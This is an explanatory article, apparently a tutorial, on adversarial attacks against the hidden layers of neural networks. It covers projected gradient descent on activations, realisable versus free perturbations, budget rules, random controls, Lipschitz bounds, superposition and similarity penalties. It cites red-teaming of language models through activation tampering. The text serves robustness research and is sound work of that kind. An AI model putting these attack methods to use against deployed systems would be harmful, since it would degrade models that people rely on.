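# Adversarial attacks on the hidden layers of neural networks, and the similarity penalties that keep them small

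## What it means to attack a hidden layer

A neural network computes its answer in stages, or layers. An image classifier, for example, turns pixel values into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and after several such steps outputs a score for each class. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for a given input are called its activations.

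An adversarial attack searches for a small change that makes a neural network answer wrongly. Usually the change is made to the input. A hidden-layer attack looks for a change to the activations instead, and an input that would produce that change may not exist. The idea goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a picture imperceptibly so that its activations resembled those of a picture from another class. Their method needs only a target image and a choice of layer, not a target label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

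### Adversarial examples, budgets and gradient steps

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an adversarial example as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a classifier recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence but misclassifies it after each pixel value is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

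Similarity is usually measured with a norm, a rule that gives a list of numbers a single size. The L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 4/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both. The budget, ε, is the largest size a test allows, so it is only meaningful for a stated norm.

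An attack looks for a change μ to the input x, with ‖μ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the network f give a wrong class for x + μ. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) also require that the network classify the original image correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted μ. Evaluators can't check every μ, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

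The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made common. One step is

$$\mu^{t+1} = P_\varepsilon\big(\mu^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x+\mu^{t}), y))\big).$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the true class y. Its gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The step moves every value by α in that direction, and P then returns the result to the allowed region. Under L∞, this means cutting any entry beyond ±ε back to ±ε. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps at ε = 4/255, though some images take thousands.

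### Cutting the network in two

Pick one hidden layer and cut the network there, as Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, do. The lower part h runs from the input to the cut, the upper part g from the cut to the output, so that

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad z = h(x).$$

A hidden-layer perturbation δ is a change added to the activations z, so that the network outputs g(z + δ). It is realisable if some permitted input change μ gives h(x + μ) = h(x) + δ. It is free if the attacker chose it without checking whether any input produces it, so a free perturbation may or may not be realisable.

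A toy example shows two ways a perturbation can fail to be realisable. Let h map two inputs to three activations, z = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁), so that the third activation always equals the sum of the first two. The perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) satisfies that relation, and μ = (0.1, 0) produces it. No input perturbation produces δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0), which violates the relation. The perturbation δ = (1, 1, 2) satisfies the relation but requires μ = (1, 0), which exceeds an input budget of 0.1.

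Real networks are not linear, but close to a given input they nearly are, and the Jacobian J describes them there. It is a matrix with a row for each activation and a column for each input value; each entry gives the rate at which that activation changes with that input. For small μ,

$$h(x+\mu) \approx h(x) + J\mu,$$

so to first order the realisable perturbations are the vectors Jμ with μ inside the budget. If the layer has more activations than the network has inputs, these vectors cannot fill the space, just as the toy case only ever reaches a plane in three dimensions. Other limits have nothing to do with counting. Many layers end by replacing negative numbers with zero, and at such a layer no input gives a negative activation.

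*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under assumptions about smooth layers and randomly drawn starting weights, that steering a language model almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at every word position. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, so the activations they can produce are scattered points in a continuous space. Even a vector built to hit one of these points at one position misses at the next. Mishra and colleagues also ran an inversion algorithm on three small models. It recovered the prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

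Exact equality is a very strict requirement, though, because almost any vector misses a finite set of points. The same argument applies to digital images, since there are finitely many of them too. The theorem doesn't establish whether some prompt comes close enough for g to give the same answer, and Mishra and colleagues list that question as future work. So a practical test has to measure the remaining distance between h(x + μ) and z + δ and, most importantly, check whether f itself fails on x + μ.

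Malware detection has had the same difficulty for longer. A malware detector works on features extracted from a program, and there is no clear way to turn a chosen set of features back into a program that runs. Editing the program to change one feature tends to change others, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls side-effect features. By its count, roughly 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many of those changed only the features, not an actual program.

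### Three procedures under one name

"Latent" is the common word for hidden, and "latent attack" covers procedures that change quite different things. Guo and colleagues define latent-space attacks as manipulations of a model's own intermediate representations, but their general diagram shows an encoder, a perturbed code and a decoder, and their survey covers both kinds of attack. Readers therefore need to know what the attacker altered before they interpret a result described as a latent attack.

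The simplest version leaves the input alone and edits the activations:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

h only supplies the starting point z, so a successful attack shows that g gives a wrong answer for some activations within ε of z. The whole network, f, can still be robust. Kumari and colleagues explain this using Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, and the constant of f is at most the product of those of g and h. If h shrinks every change to a hundredth of its size and g magnifies changes up to fiftyfold, the whole network at least halves any change to its input, although g looks fragile by itself. In image classifiers trained on perturbed inputs (adversarial training), they found that the upper parts were less robust than the whole network.

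Free perturbations of size up to ε include all the realisable ones of that size, so if g withstood every one of them, no input that moves the activations by ε or less could change the answer. But a failed attack does not prove that g withstands them all, and an input well within the pixel budget may move the activations by more than ε.

A different procedure changes the input and uses the activations as a target:

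$$\min_{\|\mu\|\le\varepsilon} \big\|h(x+\mu) - (z+\delta)\big\|.$$

Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack first finds a δ that makes g fail, then looks for an input perturbation μ that produces δ at the hidden layer, and repeats these two steps. The budget here applies to the input, and a test has to state it separately from any budget on δ. When the attack succeeds, x + μ is an ordinary adversarial example, which anyone can check by running f on it. This proves as much as a success with PGD, even when μ reproduces δ poorly at the hidden layer. A failed attack may mean that no permitted input produces δ or that the optimiser stopped too early, and neither shows that the network is robust.

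The remaining procedure uses a generative model, whose decoder turns a compact code into an image. The attacker changes the code and decodes the result. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, do this with a generative adversarial network, partly to avoid a strict limit on the size of the change. The code usually belongs to a different network from the one being tested. The decoder produces an actual input, so realisability is not in question, but the correct label may be. In Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), *LatentPoison*, the altered code turns a smiling face into an unsmiling one, and a classifier that then reports "no smile" is right. To prove an error, the tester must show that the decoded image still belongs to the original class.

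### Who can reach the activations

Anyone who has the weights can run h, stop, add δ and continue with g. That includes the developer, an outside tester with full access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model. NIST lists six capabilities an attacker might have, including control of the model's parameters, control of test data and query access. It does not list control of the activations at run time, which in practice comes with having the model.

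Testers often edit a hidden layer only as a means to another end. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) state that the threat they consider is not an attacker with access to the hidden layers. They train against free perturbations in the hope of covering inputs that nobody has thought of, and they consider it an advantage that some of these perturbations correspond to no input. When a model's weights are open, the edit can itself be the threat, and perturbations that correspond to no input then also count as attacks.

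An attacker may also sit between two parts of a network, for example when a small device runs h and sends z over a wireless link to a server that runs g. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) consider an attacker who can only intercept and replace what passes between the two, and who knows neither the model nor the original image. The attacker collects transmitted activations, trains an autoencoder on them, blends the code of the current activations with another code, and sends on the decoded result. A setting ν between 0 and 1 controls how much of the other code is blended in. Creswell and colleagues describe an attacker in the same position, between the sender and receiver of an autoencoder's code.

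With the classifier AlexNet cut at layer 3, the attack succeeded 98.72% of the time at ν = 0.6. It also succeeded 83.33% of the time at ν = 0, where the attacker blends in nothing and the activations only pass through the attacker's autoencoder. Most of the damage at that layer therefore seems to come from the autoencoder copying the activations badly rather than from the attacker choosing a good direction. Yousefi and Debroy conclude that deeper cuts are more vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. For the classifier VGG19 at ν = 0.2, the attack succeeded less often at layer 20 than at layer 12 (48.91% versus 82.97%), but it was harder to notice because the average confidence was higher (82.87% versus 42.18%).

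Everyone else can only submit inputs, so the only perturbations they can cause are realisable ones, meaning those that some input produces. A tester making a claim about such users has to find an input that causes the perturbation. Mishra and colleagues argue that successfully steering a model from inside is not evidence that a prompt could do the same.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 versions of one language model, each trained to forget a body of knowledge, through both their inputs and their hidden layers. Versions that were more vulnerable to hidden-layer perturbations tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks too. This is compatible with the finding of Mishra and colleagues, who deny that a particular edit implies a matching prompt, because a correlation across models doesn't require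 one. It is unclear how far the correlation extends. All 65 versions descend from a single model, and the link was weaker against a separate set of proprietary attacks, for which the methods that still predicted well were pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. Still, a search over inputs gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and a hidden-layer test can suggest that the search has missed something.

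### Reasons for working there

An attack on a hidden layer often has to produce an input anyway, so targeting the layer needs a justification. Three justifications are common, and each needs testing.

Casper and colleagues hypothesise that a network's representations grow more compressed and abstract from layer to layer, so a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger by perturbing a hidden layer. Shukla and Banerjee expect such perturbations to help explain a model's errors as well. That would require evidence that a direction in the activations corresponds to a property people can name, and a changed output alone is not enough to show this.

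An attack can also transfer, which means it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. Guo and colleagues argue that hidden-layer attacks generally transfer better because networks of different design learn similar high-level features. The perturbation δ cannot be applied to a network whose layers have different sizes, so the attacker transfers the input made from it. A fair comparison with an input attack gives both attacks the same budget.

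Attacking a hidden layer also takes less computation than attacking the input, because computing δ only requires backpropagating through g. If the cut lies two thirds of the way up and all layers take about the same amount of computation, each attack step takes roughly a third of the work of a step at the input. Adversarial training repeats these steps for every batch of data. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) builds a training method on gradients taken at the hidden layers. Faster training is useful only if the trained model also resists attacks on its inputs.

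## Choosing the layer and computing the perturbation

A network with three activations is enough to show how a tester finds a free perturbation. The lower part h multiplies a two-number input x by a matrix W:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=h(x)=Wx.$$

The input x = (1, 1) gives the activations z = (1, 1, 2). From these, the upper part g computes the score s = z₁ + z₂ − 1.5. The network outputs class A if the score is above zero and class B if it is below. Here s = 0.5, so the output is A.

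Raising z₁ or z₂ by one raises the score by one, and z₃ has no effect. The gradient of the score with respect to the activations is therefore (1, 1, 0), which has an L2 length of √2, or about 1.414. Moving the activations a distance r directly against the gradient lowers the score by 1.414r, so the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has length 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the best perturbation is δ = (−0.354, −0.354, 0). It lowers the score by 0.707, to −0.207, which changes the network's output to B.

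This δ is a free perturbation. W makes z₃ equal to z₁ + z₂ for every input, but δ leaves z₃ at 2 while lowering z₁ + z₂ to 1.29, so no input produces the perturbed z.

The same division gives the exact answer at the last hidden layer of any classifier whose final step is linear. If class c has score s_c = w_c·z + b_c, the shortest perturbation that raises a rival class k to a tie with the true class y has length (s_y − s_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖, and the tester takes the smallest value over all rivals. At earlier layers, g is no longer linear, so the tester has to search for the shortest perturbation.

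### The search, step by step

Projected gradient descent works at a hidden layer much as it does at the input, except that the loop only runs through g:

1. Run the clean input x through h once and store the activations z.
2. Start with δ = 0, or with a small random δ inside the budget.
3. Run g on z + δ, compute the loss against the true class, and backpropagate as far as the cut. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
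4. Move δ a short distance along that gradient.
5. If δ is now outside the budget, project it back.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then run g on the final z + δ and record the answer.

With an L2 budget, one round of steps 3 to 5 is

$$\delta^{t+1}=P_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(g(z+\delta^{t}),y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(g(z+\delta^{t}),y)\|_2}\right),\qquad P_\varepsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right).$$

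With an L∞ budget, the step and the projection are the same as at the input.

The small example uses −s as the loss, a step size of 0.2 and a budget of 0.5. The first step lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.217, and the second lowers it to −0.066, which flips the class. The third step would increase the length of δ to 0.6, so the projection shortens δ to 0.5, and the score ends at −0.207.

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) implements the loop in PyTorch with a hook, a function that intercepts a layer's output and replaces it before the next layer runs. The method takes three steps and projects onto an L2 ball. It aims to improve accuracy on ordinary images rather than to test robustness, and it computes one δ for all the images of a class from their averaged gradient. A shared δ can't raise the loss on an image more than the best δ for that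 image alone, so a robustness test should compute a separate δ for each image. It should also take more steps if the loss is still rising after three.

The attack has to recompute the gradient at every step because the gradient is only accurate close to the current activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, show how poor a predictor a single gradient can be. They reworded multiple-choice questions and tried to predict which rewordings would make the language model Qwen3-32B lose a correct answer. One prediction multiplied the shift in activations halfway up the network by the gradient there. It scored 0.683 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The model's lead for the right answer on the original question, which carries no information about the rewording, scored 0.869.

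Some testers also limit the activations themselves. Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest clean activation in the current batch, to exclude values the network never uses. All neurons share this range, so the limit is loose for a neuron that normally varies little. The result also depends on the rest of the batch. In the small example, a batch containing only x = (1, 1) has activations between 1 and 2, and clipping to that range blocks the attack, which has to lower z₁ and z₂ below 1. Adding the input (0, 0) to the batch extends the range down to 0, and the attack succeeds again.

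### Random perturbations as a control

A tester also needs to try random perturbations with the same norm as the attack, to check whether a random change of that size would have flipped the answer too. In the small example, a random δ of length 0.5 flips the class about 15% of the time, which is high because the layer has only three activations. In a layer with d activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the gradient. With 4,096 activations, a random perturbation therefore typically moves a nearly linear score about 1/64 as far as the best perturbation of equal length.

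A random control perturbation should match the adversarial one in size. Under an L∞ budget, sign steps usually push most entries of δ to +ε or −ε, whereas entries drawn uniformly between those limits have a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε. Setting each entry to +ε or −ε at random gives a fairer control.

If random perturbations do about as well as optimised ones, either the budget is too large or the search is failing. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) set the budget as a share of the largest activation and found that optimised perturbations changed the behaviour of deliberately weakened language models far more often than random ones.

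Comparing random and meaningful directions may still be unfair even when the vectors have equal length, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector drawn evenly from all directions mostly points where they hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that this could explain part of the difference in their effects. It compares several controls built from the network's own activations, such as the difference between the activations of two unrelated inputs, and finds that some change the output more than others.

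Hu and colleagues used a control of this kind to test whether a perturbation's direction matters apart from its size. They took 37 cases in which a reworded question had led Qwen3-32B to a wrong answer, and shifted one component's activations by the difference between the original and reworded questions. This restored the right answer in 16 cases. Random directions of matched size restored it in none of 148 attempts. Differences borrowed from other questions with the same answer letter restored it in 10 of 148, so information about the letter explains only a small part of the effect. The 37 cases come from only 23 questions, and the intervention repairs errors instead of causing them, but the experiment is a good model for a control because it rules out a specific alternative explanation.

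The same check can be applied to a whole set of directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies a subspace (all combinations of a small set of directions) in which attacks on the input should lie. Deleting the part of each perturbation inside that subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal dimension cut it only to 25.42%.

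### Setting the budget

A budget such as 4/255 has a fixed meaning at the input because all pixel values share the same scale. Activations have no fixed scale. If we multiply W in the small example by 100 and have g divide z₁ and z₂ by 100 before adding them, the network gives the same score for every input, but the shortest free perturbation that flips the class grows from 0.354 to 35.4. A budget of 0.5 is therefore enough to flip the class in the original network but not in the rescaled one.

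*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the first layer of a text model. During training, the model could make any perturbation of fixed size insignificant by learning very large embeddings, so the paper normalises the embeddings first.

Small changes to individual activations can also add up to a large change when a layer is wide. If each of 4,096 activations moves by 0.1, the total L2 length is 6.4. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reports that noise of magnitude 0.1 in the embeddings of Llama-3-8B had over 14 times the norm of the clean embeddings. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) test perturbations that they call minor, but their scaling gives each one the same L2 length as the activations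 it changes. For language models, a tester also has to say whether the budget limits each word position or all of them together, because perturbations of length ε at each of 100 positions have a combined L2 length of 10ε.

Kumari and colleagues tie the budget to something a tester can measure, namely how far ordinary input attacks shift the activations. They run PGD on the input of each test image, pass the clean and the attacked image through h, record the largest change in any activation, and average over the test set. For layer l the budget is

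$$\varepsilon_l = c\cdot \operatorname*{Mean}_{x\in\text{test}}\big\|h_l(x)-h_l(x^{\text{adv}})\big\|_\infty .$$

Their formula makes the budget proportional to the average largest shift but leaves the constant c free. With c = 1 the two are equal. Setting c = 0.5 halves the budget and makes the same network look more robust, so anyone who reports a result under this rule has to state c.

The rule solves the problem of scale, because multiplying the activations by 100 also multiplies the measured shift, and therefore the budget, by 100. But it can allow a much larger perturbation than the input attack caused. Suppose an input attack moves one activation out of 1,000 by 1 and the rest by 0.1, for a total L2 length of about 3.3. An L∞ budget of 1 lets all of them move by 1, for a length of 31.6.

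The same is true of the small example. The input perturbation μ = (−0.1, −0.1) shifts the activations by (−0.1, −0.1, −0.2) and lowers the score by 0.2. The largest of these shifts has size 0.2, so with c = 1 a free attack can lower z₁ and z₂ by 0.2 each. This lowers the score by 0.4, twice as much as the input attack used to set the budget.

The result also depends on which input attack the tester uses. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) plots clean and attacked digits by their activations in the last hidden layer of small networks. The two groups moved further apart as the input budget grew, and at every budget an L∞ attack separated them less visibly than an L2 attack or a single-step attack. The plots show two-dimensional projections rather than measured distances, but they still justify reporting the norm and budget of the calibrating attack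 along with c.

Other rules are simpler to apply. When Casper and colleagues compare layers, they make the budget a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. Two further rules adjust it for depth, and they disagree about the direction. Li multiplies the budget by 0.7 for every layer between the cut and the output, on the grounds that later layers amplify a change made early on. The first of four layers then gets 0.34 times the budget of the fourth. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) perturbs several layers of an image classifier and sets

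$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\varepsilon,$$

where d_l is the number of activations in layer l and d_in the number of input values. If all layers are equally wide, the fourth layer gets a quarter of the first layer's budget. Both rules were tuned to give good training results, and neither tells a tester which layer is more fragile.

Using a single radius for the whole layer also assumes that its activations are roughly similar in size, which is often untrue. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the others, and finds them in image classifiers as well as language models. A layer typically has fewer than ten of them. If the largest activation is 1,000 and the rest are near 1, a budget of 0.1% of the largest lets every ordinary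 activation change by its full size while barely affecting the large one.

These few activations matter for robustness. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Setting four random ones to zero left it at 38.75%. Zeroing the largest four also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 71.88% to 59.38%, so some of the lost robustness may come from general damage to the model.

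One remedy is to give each neuron a budget proportional to how much it normally varies. Casper and colleagues tried this and found no clear difference in their training results. It also might not help with massive activations, which are large but often nearly the same for every input, so a budget based on variation would leave them almost fixed.

### Fragility at different depths

Kumari and colleagues used budgets set by their rule to measure how well each upper part of a network withstands PGD on its activations. They tested image classifiers trained to resist input attacks with other researchers' adversarial training method, on five datasets ranging from handwritten digits to a subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, their classifier had 87.25% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.01% for one trained normally.

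On every dataset, the upper parts were less robust than the whole network. Robustness generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then rose again in the last few layers. This result was important in 2019 because resistance to input attacks had seemed to be a property of the network as a whole. The results are plotted as curves for relatively small classifiers, and their height depends on the unstated constant c. The budget also differs between layers, so part of the trend with depth could come from how input attacks spread through the network rather than from weakness in g. Repeating the experiment with several values of c would help separate these explanations.

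Two years later, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, studied which layers have to change before a network resists attacks on its input. They retrained different portions of image classifiers on clean or attacked images and found that susceptibility to attack goes with the early layers. Retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with that of Kumari and colleagues, who studied how later layers respond to direct edits to their activations. A network can have early layers that keep input attacks small and later layers that would fail if the attacks reached them.

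### Why a robust network can have fragile parts

The argument with Lipschitz constants makes this precise. If h magnifies any change by at most L_h and g by at most L_g, then for any two inputs x and x′

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(x'))\|\le L_g\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_g L_h\,\|x-x'\| ,$$

so the constant of the whole network is at most L_g L_h. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves the bound in this way for any pair of functions. It follows that two robust parts make a robust whole, provided "robust" means a small constant.

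The bound also gives a guarantee. If the score is 0.5 above the boundary, no input change shorter than 0.5/(L_g L_h) can flip the class. In the small example L_g is √2 and L_h is √3, the most that W can stretch any vector, so the product is about 2.45 and the guaranteed distance is 0.204. The true distance is larger. In terms of the input, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, whose constant is √2, and flipping it takes an input change of length 0.354. (This equals the length of the shortest free perturbation only because of the numbers chosen here.)

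The gap arises because the product assumes the worst case in both parts at once. W stretches the direction (1, 1) the most, but it puts much of the stretched vector into z₃, which g ignores. These gaps multiply in a deep network, so ten of this size would make the bound 243 times too large. The usual bound for a whole network is the product of the largest stretch of every weight matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be far too conservative. For the same reason, forcing every layer to have a small constant can be too strict. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* argues that such layer-by-layer limits are tighter than robustness requires and reduce the network's ability to fit complicated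 functions.

A small Lipschitz constant for f puts no limit on L_g, because h may shrink every change before it reaches g. A large L_g can also come from scaling alone. Dividing the activations by 100 and multiplying them back in g makes L_g a hundred times larger without changing f. A budget tied to the size of the activations removes that effect, but it can't remove fragility in directions that h never produces, where a free perturbation can break g even though no input could.

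Kumari and colleagues also estimated the constants directly, by adding noise and recording the largest ratio of output change to input change. The estimate for the whole network was lower with adversarial training than with normal training, but the estimates for the upper parts showed no such pattern. This agrees with the PGD results. Random noise in a wide layer rarely points in the steepest direction, so the estimates are probably well below the true constants.

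Robustness can carry over from part of a network to the whole. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a guarantee for networks whose early layers are robust, if the later layers depend strongly enough on them. A tester would need to measure this dependence before assuming that a given network meets the condition.

### Picking a layer for a test

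The best layer to perturb depends on the purpose. Li selects the layer where the perturbation changes the average loss the most. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, Li found the lowest error when perturbing at the third stage of a ResNet-110 image classifier. Perturbing several layers at once improved the result only slightly and took about 2.5 times as long. The choice also depends on the perturbation budget given to each layer, so Li's rule will hardly ever select an early layer if early layers have very small budgets.

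Casper and colleagues, who wanted protection against unforeseen failures, got the best results in an image classifier by perturbing it just after the last convolution, near the output. In a 24-layer text classifier, layer 3 worked best. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared single layers of the language model Qwen3-8B and found that training against perturbations in layers 8 to 16 reduced successful attacks the most. Perturbing the embedding layer or the final layers was much less effective. These studies judged layers by how well the training worked, not by where a finished model is weakest.

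The most fragile layer may be a poor choice for an attack that must end in a real input. When Kumari and colleagues turned hidden-layer perturbations back into images, the first or second layer they sampled worked best, although deeper layers were easier to break when the perturbation did not have to correspond to an image. Attacking a deeper layer takes less computation per step but leaves more of the network to invert. If the model is small enough, it is safest to attack every layer under one budget rule and report all the results, because a single layer picked afterwards for its high success rate will make the model look worse than a typical layer would.

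### Interference between features

The Lipschitz argument allows for fragile directions but doesn't identify them. Elhage and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2022, and two more recent studies have tested and extended it. In their account, a network represents each feature, meaning a property of its input such as "is in French", as a direction in the activations. A layer with a few hundred activations has room for only a few hundred directions at right angles to one another, but networks seem to represent many more features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

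Overlap causes interference. If z is a sum of feature directions v_i of length 1, each multiplied by the strength a_i of that feature, then reading off feature j gives

$$v_j\cdot z = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to the target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It usually stays small because only a few features are active in any ordinary input. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing each sign so that they all push the reading the same way. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading. With random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel and leave about 0.05. On this account, an optimised perturbation looks like noise because it combines many features unrelated to the target.

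In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on small linear networks that represent many classes with a few activations. For these networks, theory gives the exact direction of the best attack at the hidden layer, which is w_k − w_j, the new class's direction minus the original class's. The researchers computed the matching input perturbation and compared it with the one projected gradient descent (PGD) found. The cosine between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions had a cosine of 0.00. When the layer had one dimension per class and the network could keep the classes at right angles, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example.

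The pattern also appeared in vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted before the output. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Interference therefore explains much of an attack's effect in a tightly compressed layer but fairly little in a wider one, where attacks still succeed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

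Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and among the networks they compared, average interference was about twice as high in those trained without it. They also argue that the effect compounds across layers, because the unwanted activations of one layer become the input of the next. That would give a hidden-layer attacker an advantage, since a free perturbation can activate any combination of features at the chosen layer without building it up from the pixels.

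Evidence from full-sized networks is more indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations using a few active features, on versions of the image classifier ResNet-18. The autoencoders did better on the more robust versions, as expected if those had less superposition. But nobody can yet vary the amount of superposition in such a network to see whether its robustness changes. Stevinson and colleagues took their direct measurements at the output end, where the class directions can be read from the weights. At a middle layer, a tester would first have to find the features, so the result would depend on the method for finding them as well as on whether the explanation is correct.

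## Limiting the perturbation with a similarity penalty

Projection keeps a perturbation within its budget by shortening it whenever a step takes it too far. A similarity penalty puts a price on distance instead, and the search settles where moving further would cost more than it gains:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(g(z+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,D(z+\delta,\,z).$$

D is a distance between the perturbed and the clean activations. Each unit of that distance is penalized by λ units of loss. A hard bound instead allows every perturbation with D ≤ ε without penalty and forbids those with larger D.

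### When each method is practical

A hard bound is simpler than a penalty when D is a norm of the numbers the attack edits. Projection takes one multiplication for an L2 ball and one clipping step for an L∞ ball. The tester also knows the largest possible perturbation in advance, so results for different images can be compared at the same ε. There is therefore little reason to use a penalty for a free perturbation with an L2 budget.

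Projection is difficult when D measures distance in a different place from where the attack makes its changes. If the attack changes pixels but D compares activations, the tester must solve a separate optimisation problem to find an image whose activations lie within ε of the clean ones. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance computed from a network's activations and had to approximate the projection with an iterative search. A penalty requires only the gradient of D, which backpropagation computes.

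Penalties are also common in attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks, calls these minimum-norm attacks, as opposed to fixed-budget attacks such as PGD. They must make the classifier wrong, and no simple projection can enforce that constraint. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), penalties work with almost any distance but converge slowly and need a well-chosen weight, while methods designed around one norm are fast but don't carry over to other distances.

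### What the penalty weight controls

In the small example from the previous section, the activations (1, 1, 2) give a score of 0.5, and the class flips from A to B below zero. A perturbation of length r lowers the score by at most 1.414r, where 1.414 is the length of the gradient. With −s as the loss and a squared L2 penalty, the attack maximises

$$1.414\,r-\lambda r^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{1.414}{2\lambda}.$$

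At λ = 1 the perturbation has length 0.707 and flips the class, but at λ = 4 its length is 0.177, which is too short to flip it. The boundary lies at λ = 2, where the perturbation has length 0.354, the shortest that brings the score to zero.

A hinge penalty charges nothing up to an allowance and a constant rate beyond it. With an allowance of 0.5 the attack maximises

$$1.414\,r-\lambda\max(0,\;r-0.5).$$

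Beyond a length of 0.5, each extra unit of length improves the attack term by 1.414 and increases the penalty by λ. At λ = 2 the penalty outweighs the improvement, so the perturbation stays at 0.5. At λ = 1 the improvement always outweighs the penalty, so the perturbation grows for as long as the search runs.

| Penalty | λ | Length of δ | Final score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.707 | −0.5 | B |
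| Squared | 4 | 0.177 | 0.25 | A |
| Hinge, allowance 0.5 | 1 | grows without limit | falls without limit | B |
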